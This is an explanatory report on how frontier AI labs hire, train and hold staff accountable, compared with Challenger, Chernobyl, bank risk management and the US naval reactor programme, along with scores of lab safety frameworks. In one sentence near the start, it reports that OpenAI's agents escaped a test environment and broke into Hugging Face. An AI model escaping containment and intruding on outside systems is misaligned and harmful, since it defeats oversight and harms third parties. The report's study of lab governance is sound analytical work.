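# Credentials, staff training and accountability in frontier AI labs

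## The question, the competing views and the kinds of evidence

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most discussed, and Google, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) run others. These companies largely decide for themselves whom to hire for dangerous work, what new staff must learn, which rules to write down and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Older hazardous industries have less freedom. Airline pilots must hold a licence, and nuclear reactor operators must take examinations before they run a reactor. Whether AI labs should work the same way depends on whether written rules, entry examinations and set training make organisations in general more cohesive and more accountable for their decisions than shared habits and trusted individuals do. It also depends on whether either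 arrangement makes accidents less likely.

By late 2026 people inside and outside the labs were arguing over this in public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious incidents. In one, in July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule or law. Safety culture here means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter.

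Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also blamed culture. He sued OpenAI in November and told reporters that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the interview behind Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the country already had plenty of laws and should apply them, and that a company can decline to launch a product it believes is unsafe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many staff no longer believed the strongest unreleased models were safe to release, and that some feared executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new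 safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Written doctrine | Written principles and rules that tell staff how to decide, such as a charter, a safety policy or an operating procedure | The allergy procedure on a restaurant kitchen's wall |
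| Credential | A formal proof of competence, such as a licence, certificate or examination pass, that a job or task requires | A driving licence |
| Formal training | A set course that all staff in a role must complete, with a check on what they learned | A lifeguard course that ends in a timed rescue |
| Informal norm | An expectation that staff share and enforce among themselves without a written rule | Dark looks for whoever leaves before the washing-up |
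| Personal authority | Power to decide that rests on who a person is and who trusts them, not on the office they hold | The aunt who settles where the family spends its holiday |
| Cohesion | The degree to which members share aims and methods and act together under pressure | A rowing crew that keeps its stroke in rough water |
| Accountability | A state in which an identifiable person must explain a decision to someone able to impose consequences | A club treasurer who presents the accounts to members who can vote her out |

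Cohesion and accountability need not go together. A crew can row well together and still refuse to tell anyone who chose the wrong course, while a club whose members cannot stand one another can have a treasurer who accounts for all its money.

### From the examination to the outcome

The case for formal methods rests on a chain of cause and effect:

1. An examination or interview selects people who can do the work.
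2. Training gives them shared methods, so that they read the same warning the same way.
3. Doctrine fixes who decides, on what evidence, and who can stop the work.
4. People then take different decisions from those they would otherwise have taken, above all under pressure.
5. Those decisions lead to fewer or milder accidents.

Selection by examination fails when nobody knows what to test, and Robinson has argued that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals, is still an unsolved scientific problem. Employers may also be unable to turn people away because researchers are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described a shortage so severe that the most elite researchers command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that has paid that much for someone is unlikely to dismiss them for failing a safety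 exam.

Training goes out of date. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in a reply to Robinson, conceded that safety practices that worked for the models of 2025 no longer suffice to prevent serious incidents. A course from that year would therefore already need rewriting. Evidence from fields that change more slowly gives more support to the link between training and safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what industrial disasters can teach AI developers, cites research in which team training improved safety substantially where it helped operators get past hierarchy and rigid roles and form a shared understanding of what the system was doing.

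Doctrine can name who decides without giving that person the power to do so. Kroll and colleagues' list of symptoms in AI companies includes a safety review without a veto. They also distinguish permission to raise a concern from a prior agreement that the concern will settle the matter. Without that agreement, staff have to argue the case again each time, often against a deadline.

Silicon Valley Bank is their example of a warning that never influenced the decision. The bank had specialist staff, a method and a procedure, but it kept carrying more risk than it could bear. Its risk department ran a stress test using its own models and found the bond portfolio vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions about deposit income. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and the bank collapsed.

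The last link can fail even when everyone follows the manual. The operators at Chernobyl insisted to investigators that they had followed procedure, and Kroll and colleagues attribute the disaster to interactions between parts that each worked as designed.

Cohesion helps a group carry out its decisions faster, whether they are good or bad. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, credits Anthropic with real effort on its safety culture but reports that many staff believe they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. Such a belief unites people whether or not it is true. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping systems safe requires. A company would give that explanation whether it was guarding dangerous secrets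 or closing ranks against critics.

### Authority, rules and accidents

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber asked why people accept orders as legitimate. His three answers were law, charisma and custom. Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office under rules they accept. Under charismatic authority, they are devoted to a person they think exceptional. A bureaucracy in Weber's sense relies on legal authority. Its officials have defined powers, keep written files and are appointed for their technical qualifications, as shown by an examination or diploma. People obey whoever holds the post, so authority continues when one official replaces another. Charismatic authority can break with precedent suddenly, but it depends on continued success and has no settled way to pass to a successor.

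The labs mix the two. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Staff also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Researchers' jobs give them no vote on either matter. Their influence rested on their reputation and on how hard they were to replace. This makes it personal authority in the sense above, and no one can hold them accountable for how they use it.

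Weber's scheme leaves open whether rules help the people under them. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys addressed this in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), which calls rules enabling when they help employees master their work, and coercive when managers use them to extract compliance from people they do not trust. Enabling rules have four features: staff can repair a procedure that fails, see why it works as it does, and see how their part fits the whole, and they may depart from it for good reason. A checklist that pilots helped to write has most of these features, while a form that exists to assign blame has none. The length of a lab's safety policy is therefore weak evidence of anything, since two companies could use the same text in opposite ways.

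In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Charles Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good their staff and however they are organised. He classified technologies by two properties, and these systems have both. They are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled obedience, and Perrow argued that no organisation can fully provide both.

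Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, looked for counter-examples and found them in settings including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would suggest. Kroll and colleagues summarise the habits this research found. Staff treat small irregularities as problems. Everyone is responsible for noticing danger, but it is clear who makes the decisions. Roles overlap so that people check one another's work, and investigators look for what to fix before they look for who is to blame.

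Both views have weaknesses. Supporters of normal accident theory can count any disaster as confirmation and attribute any clean record to luck. The reliability researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded. Those organisations also practised the same operations daily on equipment that changed slowly, whereas a frontier lab gets a new and stranger model every few months.

The idea that later writers on AI borrow most often is Diane Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed them yet. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) developed it from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. Engineers had found hot-gas damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, reviewers studied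 the damage, found grounds to tolerate it and recorded an acceptable risk, and the next crew returned safely. Everyone came to expect damage that might once have stopped the programme. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold, but NASA managers challenged their data and the manufacturer's managers reversed the advice.

Her most uncomfortable finding was that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. The agency had plenty of credentials, training and doctrine, and the drift happened through its formal reviews. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a culture that permits dissent is necessary but not enough, because dissenters also need protected channels, standing and real power over the decision.

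Their own paper turns this literature into six "unlearned lessons", failures that they see the AI industry repeating:

- Organisations misjudge risk, often because nobody assembles what scattered teams know. NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range in this way.
- Incentives favour the release. Boeing reassured regulators about a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by citing its record in a military tanker, although the two installations differed in ways that pilots never heard about.
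- Rush becomes permanent. At Chernobyl, managers put off a safety test until late at night so that the plant could help nearby factories meet their quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the hazard it had inherited.
- Bad news stays hidden, as at Silicon Valley Bank.
- Safe components do not add up to a safe system, so a good score on a benchmark (a standard test of a model) proves less than developers take it to prove.
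- Responsibility slides down to the operator. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, though the automated system had also failed to recognise her.

The Uber case complicates any plan to hold named individuals accountable. Someone blamed for harm they had no means to prevent is a scapegoat, and the organisation learns little from punishing them. Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as something a company can install like software. They note that in experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when colleagues knew the dissent was part of a procedure.

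Nearly all the paper's cases are failures, and it includes no rushed organisations that avoided accidents. It can therefore show how pressure led to a disaster, but not how much danger pressure adds on average. It also sets aside the prospect of catastrophe from future, more capable systems, which is what frightens many lab employees most.

### Three views of what is missing

Robinson is among those who want the labs to professionalise. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with experience of making airplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He asked for two changes, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduces. The first is more reliance on safety expertise from other fields. The second is new science, before the next large jump in capability, to ensure that models choose safely when nobody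 is watching. Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Others would go as far as licensing AI engineers. Robinson's second request is the difficult one, because if the science does not yet exist, a profession can certify care, record-keeping and redundancy, but not that anyone knows how to control the models. thezvi goes further, arguing that the culture Robinson wants would suit the models of six months ago but fall short for future ones.

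Those who prefer small, trusted teams with few rules start from the same ignorance of the hazards but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that when hazards are new, rules mostly address the previous surprise. The people who build a model know it better than whoever wrote last year's policy, and a dozen colleagues who trust one another can stop a project in an afternoon. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon came close to this position in defending iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Roon wrote that it was a massive success and that, if further scaling turns out to be too dangerous, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who regretted having helped to spread the term, replied that it had given companies an excuse for sloppiness. He said they shipped flaws they already knew about,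 which sped up shipping and taught them nothing. Learning from experience is easier to defend than letting the people who want to ship judge which flaws matter.

A third group thinks competition, ownership and outside enforcement decide what a lab's staff can do, so the inside of the company is the wrong place to look. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds this view, complained in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that self-policing leaves release decisions to chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest. He called for independent scientific review on the model of the US drug regulator. Six companies promised the White House in September that they would police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin puts more faith in staff, journalists and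 public anger, because he thinks governments are often too slow and companies dread losing talent. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he also attacked a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic was circulating. Under the bill, the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. If he is right, the labs are helping to design the enforcement meant to restrain them. Tom's Hardware also reports that several labs faced an antitrust suit after agreeing to slow development together. Even with outside enforcement, a lab needs someone inside with the competence and authority to carry out a regulator's order to stop, so this view still depends on some internal structure.

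### Why proof is hard to get

These views predict different things. If professionalising works, strict labs should have fewer serious accidents than equally capable lax ones. If trusted teams judge better, the strict labs should have more. If outside pressure matters most, labs with similar rivals and investors should behave alike, even if their written rules differ.

Severe accidents are too rare to settle the question. If five labs each operate for four years without a catastrophe, that makes 20 lab-years with no events. By the statistical rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each lab's yearly risk is then about 3/20, or 15%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant from year to year, but it changes as the models change. Smaller incidents are more common, but the number reported depends on how hard a lab looks and how much it publishes, so a more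 watchful lab may seem more dangerous.

Organisations also choose their own structure, which makes its effects hard to isolate. A lab with worried leaders may write a long policy and also hire careful people, and its good record may be due to the people rather than the policy. Another lab may write a long policy because it has just had an accident, which would make long policies appear to be linked to danger. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, which nobody does with governance at AI companies.

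Most records of how people at the labs made decisions are private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, would have access like an employee's. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for one participant, the testing organisation Apollo Research. Apollo sends six people for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms make evidence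 about models easier to publish than evidence about who overruled whom.

The evidence therefore relies heavily on people who have quit, anonymous staff and lawyers. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of their colleagues. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have yet to prove. Older hazardous fields can supply some of the missing evidence, because regulators and hospitals have counted accidents and deaths for decades, sometimes before and after a change in training or procedure. The labs' policies, decisions with known dates and testimony from participants can show whether a rule was followed when it mattered, but seldom what would have happened without it.

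## How AI labs select, train and direct their staff today

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI write freely about the people they want to hire and the model capabilities they consider dangerous, but much less about what staff learn after joining. Most of the public evidence on these subjects comes from the companies themselves.

### Getting in

Labs hire much as selective software companies do. In 2025 OpenAI's public interview guide described a review of the application, introductory calls, a skills test such as a shared coding session or a take-home project, and several hours of final interviews. OpenAI told applicants that it did not select by credentials. Anthropic similarly said on its careers page that candidates did not need a doctorate or previous experience in machine learning. Applicants to Anthropic also describe an interview about their values, including their views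 on the risks of AI. These steps show whether someone can write code, do research and get on with the team, but reveal little about whether that person would recognise a hazard and stop work because of it.

Labs also recruit through fellowships. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays outsiders to spend several months on a safety research project under one of its researchers, and OpenAI's Residency brings people from other fields into the company for six months. Some participants are then hired. A fellowship is in effect a very long work test, which gives future colleagues time to judge a person's character as well as their technical work. The assessment still depends on a mentor's opinion, and there is no common standard that an outsider could inspect.

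As far as public records show, none of the five labs requires staff to pass a safety examination or hold a licence before they train or release a model. A lab could still test its staff privately and would have no particular reason to announce it.

Some specialist posts require earlier experience with a hazard. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, describes Anthropic's advertisement for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives". Applicants need at least five years of direct experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and a working knowledge of dirty bombs. The person hired will design tests of what Anthropic's model, Claude, can do in these fields and run the company's rapid response when dangerous queries escalate. OpenAI reportedly advertised a nearly identical post for a researcher on biological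 and chemical risks.

Five years in weapons defence is a demanding requirement, but Anthropic alone decides whether an applicant's experience is good enough. The post also only partly addresses David Robinson's complaint that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had kept aircraft or reactors safe. A chemical weapons specialist knows what a model must not reveal, but may not know how to run a dangerous operation day after day, including when to shut it down, as someone from a reactor control room would.

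Sofi's main worry is accountability. He compares these specialists to arms treaty inspectors, who answer to governments. The labs' specialists answer to a chief executive and a board, who can overrule them for commercial reasons or dismiss them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body with 193 member states, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to show it any test results. The comparison is a little unfair, since inspectors check other people's work and Anthropic's specialist will help to run Anthropic's. Chemical plants and airlines employ safety staff on similar terms, but outsiders check them too. Sofi finds no law that requires outside checks of weapons tests at AI labs.

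### What staff learn after joining

The best-documented training is in security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's promise of "mandatory periodic infosec training", meaning training in how to protect the company's systems and secrets. The promise comes from Anthropic's own policy, and the quoted phrase doesn't specify what the training covers or whether staff can fail it. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips but also trains models, promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Drills are closer to formal training because others can see whether staff carry them out successfully.

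Security training may help employees avoid malicious attachments and lost laptops, but it does not teach engineers which test results should halt a training run. That is covered by a company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It is not known whether any of the five labs requires all its technical staff to take a course on its own framework. Stelling and colleagues mention no such course in their summary of risk culture. Without one, new staff learn what the written rules mean from nearby colleagues, and two teams may interpret the same rule differently.

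### Who runs the work, who challenges it and who audits both

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence:

- The first line is the people who run the work and own its risks. At a lab, these are the teams that train and release models.
- The second line is the specialists who set limits, watch whether the first line keeps to them and challenge its decisions.
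- The third line is the internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board.

These functions are separated because people under pressure to deliver judge their own shortcuts poorly, and their advisers can also give in over time. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department, a second-line team, adjusted its own model. An auditor with access to the board is supposed to ask about such changes.

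It can be hard to tell who makes decisions at AI labs and who is supposed to challenge them. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its scaling policy, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer makes decisions or challenges them, because the duties include both approving releases and overseeing the policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may act without the group, though a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils in its framework, but the next version replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body is supposed to object.

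Internal audit is the least developed of the three lines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what it would examine at a lab:

- At the level of the model, auditors would ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when someone is trying hard to get round them.
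- At the level of the surrounding systems, they would check who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether monitoring raises useful alarms, and whether the response team can contain an incident.
- At the level of governance, they would check whether the right people took each release decision with the right information, whether anyone overrode a safety gate, and whether the company's public statements are accurate.

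A new way of tricking a model can invalidate a model-level audit within weeks, and these audits need scarce specialists. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, auditing the tests for a single capability, cyberattack, takes 100 days. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer, since reporting lines change slowly, but they can miss technical problems. Equifax, the credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it had left unpatched a known software flaw that attackers used to break in.

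An organisation chart shows who ought to decide, and written procedures show whether a control could work in principle. To find out whether staff use the control, auditors also need interviews, incident records and sometimes the system's own logs. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a finding in which investigators cannot reconstruct an incident because routine deletion has already removed the conversations. The audit report would recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, record management's reply and name someone to fix the problem by a deadline.

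Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so two or three would come out between yearly audits. They suggest annual reviews for governance, more frequent reviews for whatever changes fastest, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after a shock. Every extra audit takes time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

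Keeping internal auditors independent is also difficult. Auditors employed by the company know it well and can see confidential information without taking it outside, but those who come from the safety team may end up checking controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The two positions are compatible if internal audit mainly serves the board and the public can rely on someone else. Gomez and colleagues base their case on professional standards and practice in other industries, and they offer no data on whether companies with internal auditors have fewer accidents.

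### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. Six other companies made the same promise but published no framework, so the sample leaves out the least forthcoming companies.

The researchers scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The possible scores for each criterion were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0 means the framework contains nothing on the subject, 25% means it gives a few details, and 75% means it covers the subject well with small gaps. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may").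 One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Total scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. On governance, the median was 20% and the five labs scored as follows:

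| Lab | Governance overall | Speaking up | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 90% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% or lower |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or lower | 0% | 10% | 10% or lower |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or lower | 10% | 10% | 10% or lower |

Within governance, companies scored highest on rules for release decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for stating who decides whether a model may proceed and on what basis. But seven scored 10% or lower for having anyone whose job is to challenge those decisions.

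Risk culture, the criterion that covers training, was among the weak points, with eight of the twelve companies scoring 10% or lower. At least two of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind must be among those eight, because Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI have three of the four higher scores. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for its drills, its interviews with engineers about early warning signs and its promise to make attention to risk part of daily work. Anthropic received 50% for its security training. xAI also received 50%, for saying that it might survey employees about where AI is heading. That score looks generous, because the scheme is meant to mark down optional promises and such a survey has little to do with how staff handle danger.

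Anthropic scored 90% on speaking up because it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if a complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation. Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies scored 10% or lower, but they list higher scores for five companies, which leaves only seven.

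To estimate how much a company could improve by adopting what others already do, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework. It would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, which is 55 percentage points above the median and the widest gap of the four groups of criteria. They suggest that governance has the widest gap because banks and nuclear operators developed risk committees and audits long ago, so the labs could copy them, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of AI. That is plausible, but the highest of twelve scores on each criterion is also more likely to be one that was too generous.

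G42's high marks should be read with some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. Companies outside the leading five, including Nvidia and G42, set the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have practices worth copying, but they may also find it easy to promise elaborate precautions against capabilities their models do not have.

### Why a good score is weak evidence of good conduct

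A company can have practices that its AI framework doesn't mention. Meta scored zero on internal audit, but it very probably employs internal auditors, since it is listed on a stock exchange and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. The zero shows only that Meta's AI framework gives those auditors no role.

A company can also do less than it promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Even keeping a promise may achieve little. A company can set a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it in time, or hire an outside auditor who lacks the necessary skill, and still score points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They scored whether a framework describes a process and could not see whether the process works.

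The results also depend on which question researchers ask. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked the same twelve frameworks for nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found accountability measures in all twelve. METR counted intentions to set up oversight, so a company could qualify with a sentence that Stelling and colleagues would score at 10%. The two teams also differ over xAI, which METR leaves off its list of eight companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 50% on a similar criterion, placing it among the top four, because it says that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

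The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers research and conduct as well as frameworks. A panel of experts gives companies letter grades in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The Index noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, although OpenAI's framework earned only 25% on the same subject. Both results can be right, since one concerns a separate policy and the other concerns what the framework promises. The Index also rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, a margin so small that a few differently worded sentences could reverse the order.

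Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy, its version 2.2, in February 2026. California law now lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A falling score could then mean worse safety or only more careful drafting.

Engineers who study hazardous industries also describe organisations by how people behave. Brundage and colleagues summarise this approach as five levels of safety culture. At the lowest level, a "pathological" organisation meets bad news with blame and denial. A "reactive" one takes safety seriously after an accident, and a "bureaucratic" one has procedures and follows them. A "proactive" organisation looks for problems before they cause accidents, and in a "generative" one, the highest level, doing so is part of everyone's ordinary work. A framework can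 show that a company has reached the bureaucratic level, at least on paper. To place it higher, an assessor would have to know what happens when an engineer notices something odd that no rule mentions.

Boeing provides an example of that kind of evidence. Some of its employees certified the company's own aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. An assessor who read only the rules would have seen a sensible arrangement with qualified people in the right posts, and would have missed these problems.

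Nobody has published comparable figures for all five AI labs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outsiders assessing an AI company's risk culture. They propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors rely mostly on the company's own account of how it is run. At the next, for about $1 million or more, auditors would interview staff in several departments to compare actual decisions with the company's policy. A full assessment of safety culture starts only at the third level, where auditors would work inside the company for years, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, by comparison, is four months long.

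## The US naval reactor programme: interviews, examinations and one admiral's authority

The US Navy operates 97 nuclear reactors, which make steam to turn its ships' propellers. Most are in submarines, where the crew lives close to the reactor. One organisation, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (usually called Naval Reactors), designs the reactors, disposes of them when they are retired, and chooses and trains the people who run them. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, founded it in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years.

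Naval Reactors has entry examinations, a compulsory course for every operator, and written procedures that crews must follow, all of which the AI labs seem to lack. Admiral Rickover's personal authority also shaped much of the programme's early character. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) attributes its safety record to his philosophy of technical excellence and personal accountability. That may be right, but the programme also had unusually forgiving reactors, steady funding and no competitors, and some of its sailors have cheated in its examinations.

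### From the interview to the control room

In May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island civilian nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how he kept reactors safe. Most of his answer, in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979), was about selection and training.

Officer selection began with a check of records. Candidates needed a college degree that included a minimum of mathematics and science, and the Navy's personnel bureau reviewed their results with help from Rickover's staff. The programme refused anyone who had committed a serious offence, and could refuse someone for repeated traffic violations.

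Those who passed went to Washington, where several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed them before he did. He interviewed every officer who wanted to join until he retired, and his interviews were tough. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that candidates sat in a chair with several inches sawn off its front legs. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* describes a candidate who said he liked hiking. Rickover promised him the job if he could prove by the next morning that he had climbed nearby Goat Mountain, which turned out to be a structure for goats in a zoo. The man jumped into the enclosure, climbed the structure while a tourist took his picture, and got the job.

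Senior naval officers kept asking Rickover to replace his interviews with an academic standard and let the course weed out weak candidates. He told Congress that the interviews saved money by catching people with good grades who would fail the course. More importantly, some candidates could pass every written exam and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea.

Nobody can check how well Rickover judged candidates, because the Navy never let the people he rejected run a reactor. Research on hiring gives some reason to doubt his judgment. In a 2022 reanalysis of many earlier studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, correlate with later job performance at about 0.42, and unstructured ones at 0.19. Rickover's interviews were extremely unstructured. The training that followed could correct his mistake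 if he admitted an unsuitable candidate, but the suitable candidates he rejected never reached it.

Successful candidates spent six months at Nuclear Power School, with about 700 hours of classes in subjects such as reactor dynamics, heat transfer and chemistry. They had a quiz every week, a two-hour examination about every ten days and a four-hour final examination. The school used no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Before students saw an examination, another instructor took it as a trial, and the commanding officer approved it. Students with below-average grades had to sign in when they studied, so that advisers could compare their hours with their results. Those who kept failing faced an oral board, and Rickover personally approved each officer's removal.

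Then came 26 weeks at a prototype, a working reactor on land built like those at sea:

1. For five weeks students attended lectures and studied on site, 12 hours a day.
2. They traced the plant's pipes and cables by hand, learned about 60 systems and drew them from memory. An instructor signed for each one, and some signatures were embossed to prevent forgery.
3. They stood watches, meaning shifts at the controls. The instructor stayed responsible but made the student do the work, asking what each step was for and what would happen if they left it out.
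4. Three examiners graded an officer's final watch independently, and all three had to pass it. One of them was Rickover's own representative. The officer also had to pass a written paper and an oral board.

At one prototype reactor, officers spent about 70% of their training watches at posts normally filled by enlisted sailors, to learn the work of the people they would supervise. Rickover refused to train beginners on simulators because he thought that if an instructor could simply reset a switch, they would come to expect their mistakes to have no consequences.

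Even after this, new arrivals had to qualify again on board their first ship before they could run its reactor, and drills and lectures continued for as long as they served. The sequence is much the same today, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), although simulators now supplement the real plants. Every officer must later pass an engineer's examination set by headquarters, and must complete a further course there before commanding a nuclear-powered ship.

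The Navy treats competence as specific to a particular plant and likely to fade without practice, whereas a driving licence certifies that someone was competent on one day, in one car. The Navy's approach is probably the more useful one for an AI lab to copy, though it would mean a new test for each new model.

### One responsible person

Rickover's best-known doctrine is that responsibility belongs to individuals, who can delegate or share it without having any less of it. He told Congress about a cartoon of the Tweed Ring, a group of corrupt New York politicians, in which the men stand in a circle and each points to his neighbour. He argued that if nobody can name the one person responsible when something goes wrong, there never was one. Rickover wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible" in a September 1979 article, which Yang reprints in *Nine Rules for Managing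 Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*.

Rickover gave people control over the things they answered for. Without that control, individual accountability could easily produce scapegoats, like the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after the Uber crash. In *Doing a Job*, Rickover (1982) recalled that when he joined the Navy's Bureau of Ships before the Second World War, one man handled design, another production, a third maintenance and a fourth money, so each could blame the others. For each type of equipment, he made one man responsible for all four. He also disliked the military habit of moving officers on every few years, because they left before the results of their decisions appeared, and their successors could then blame them.

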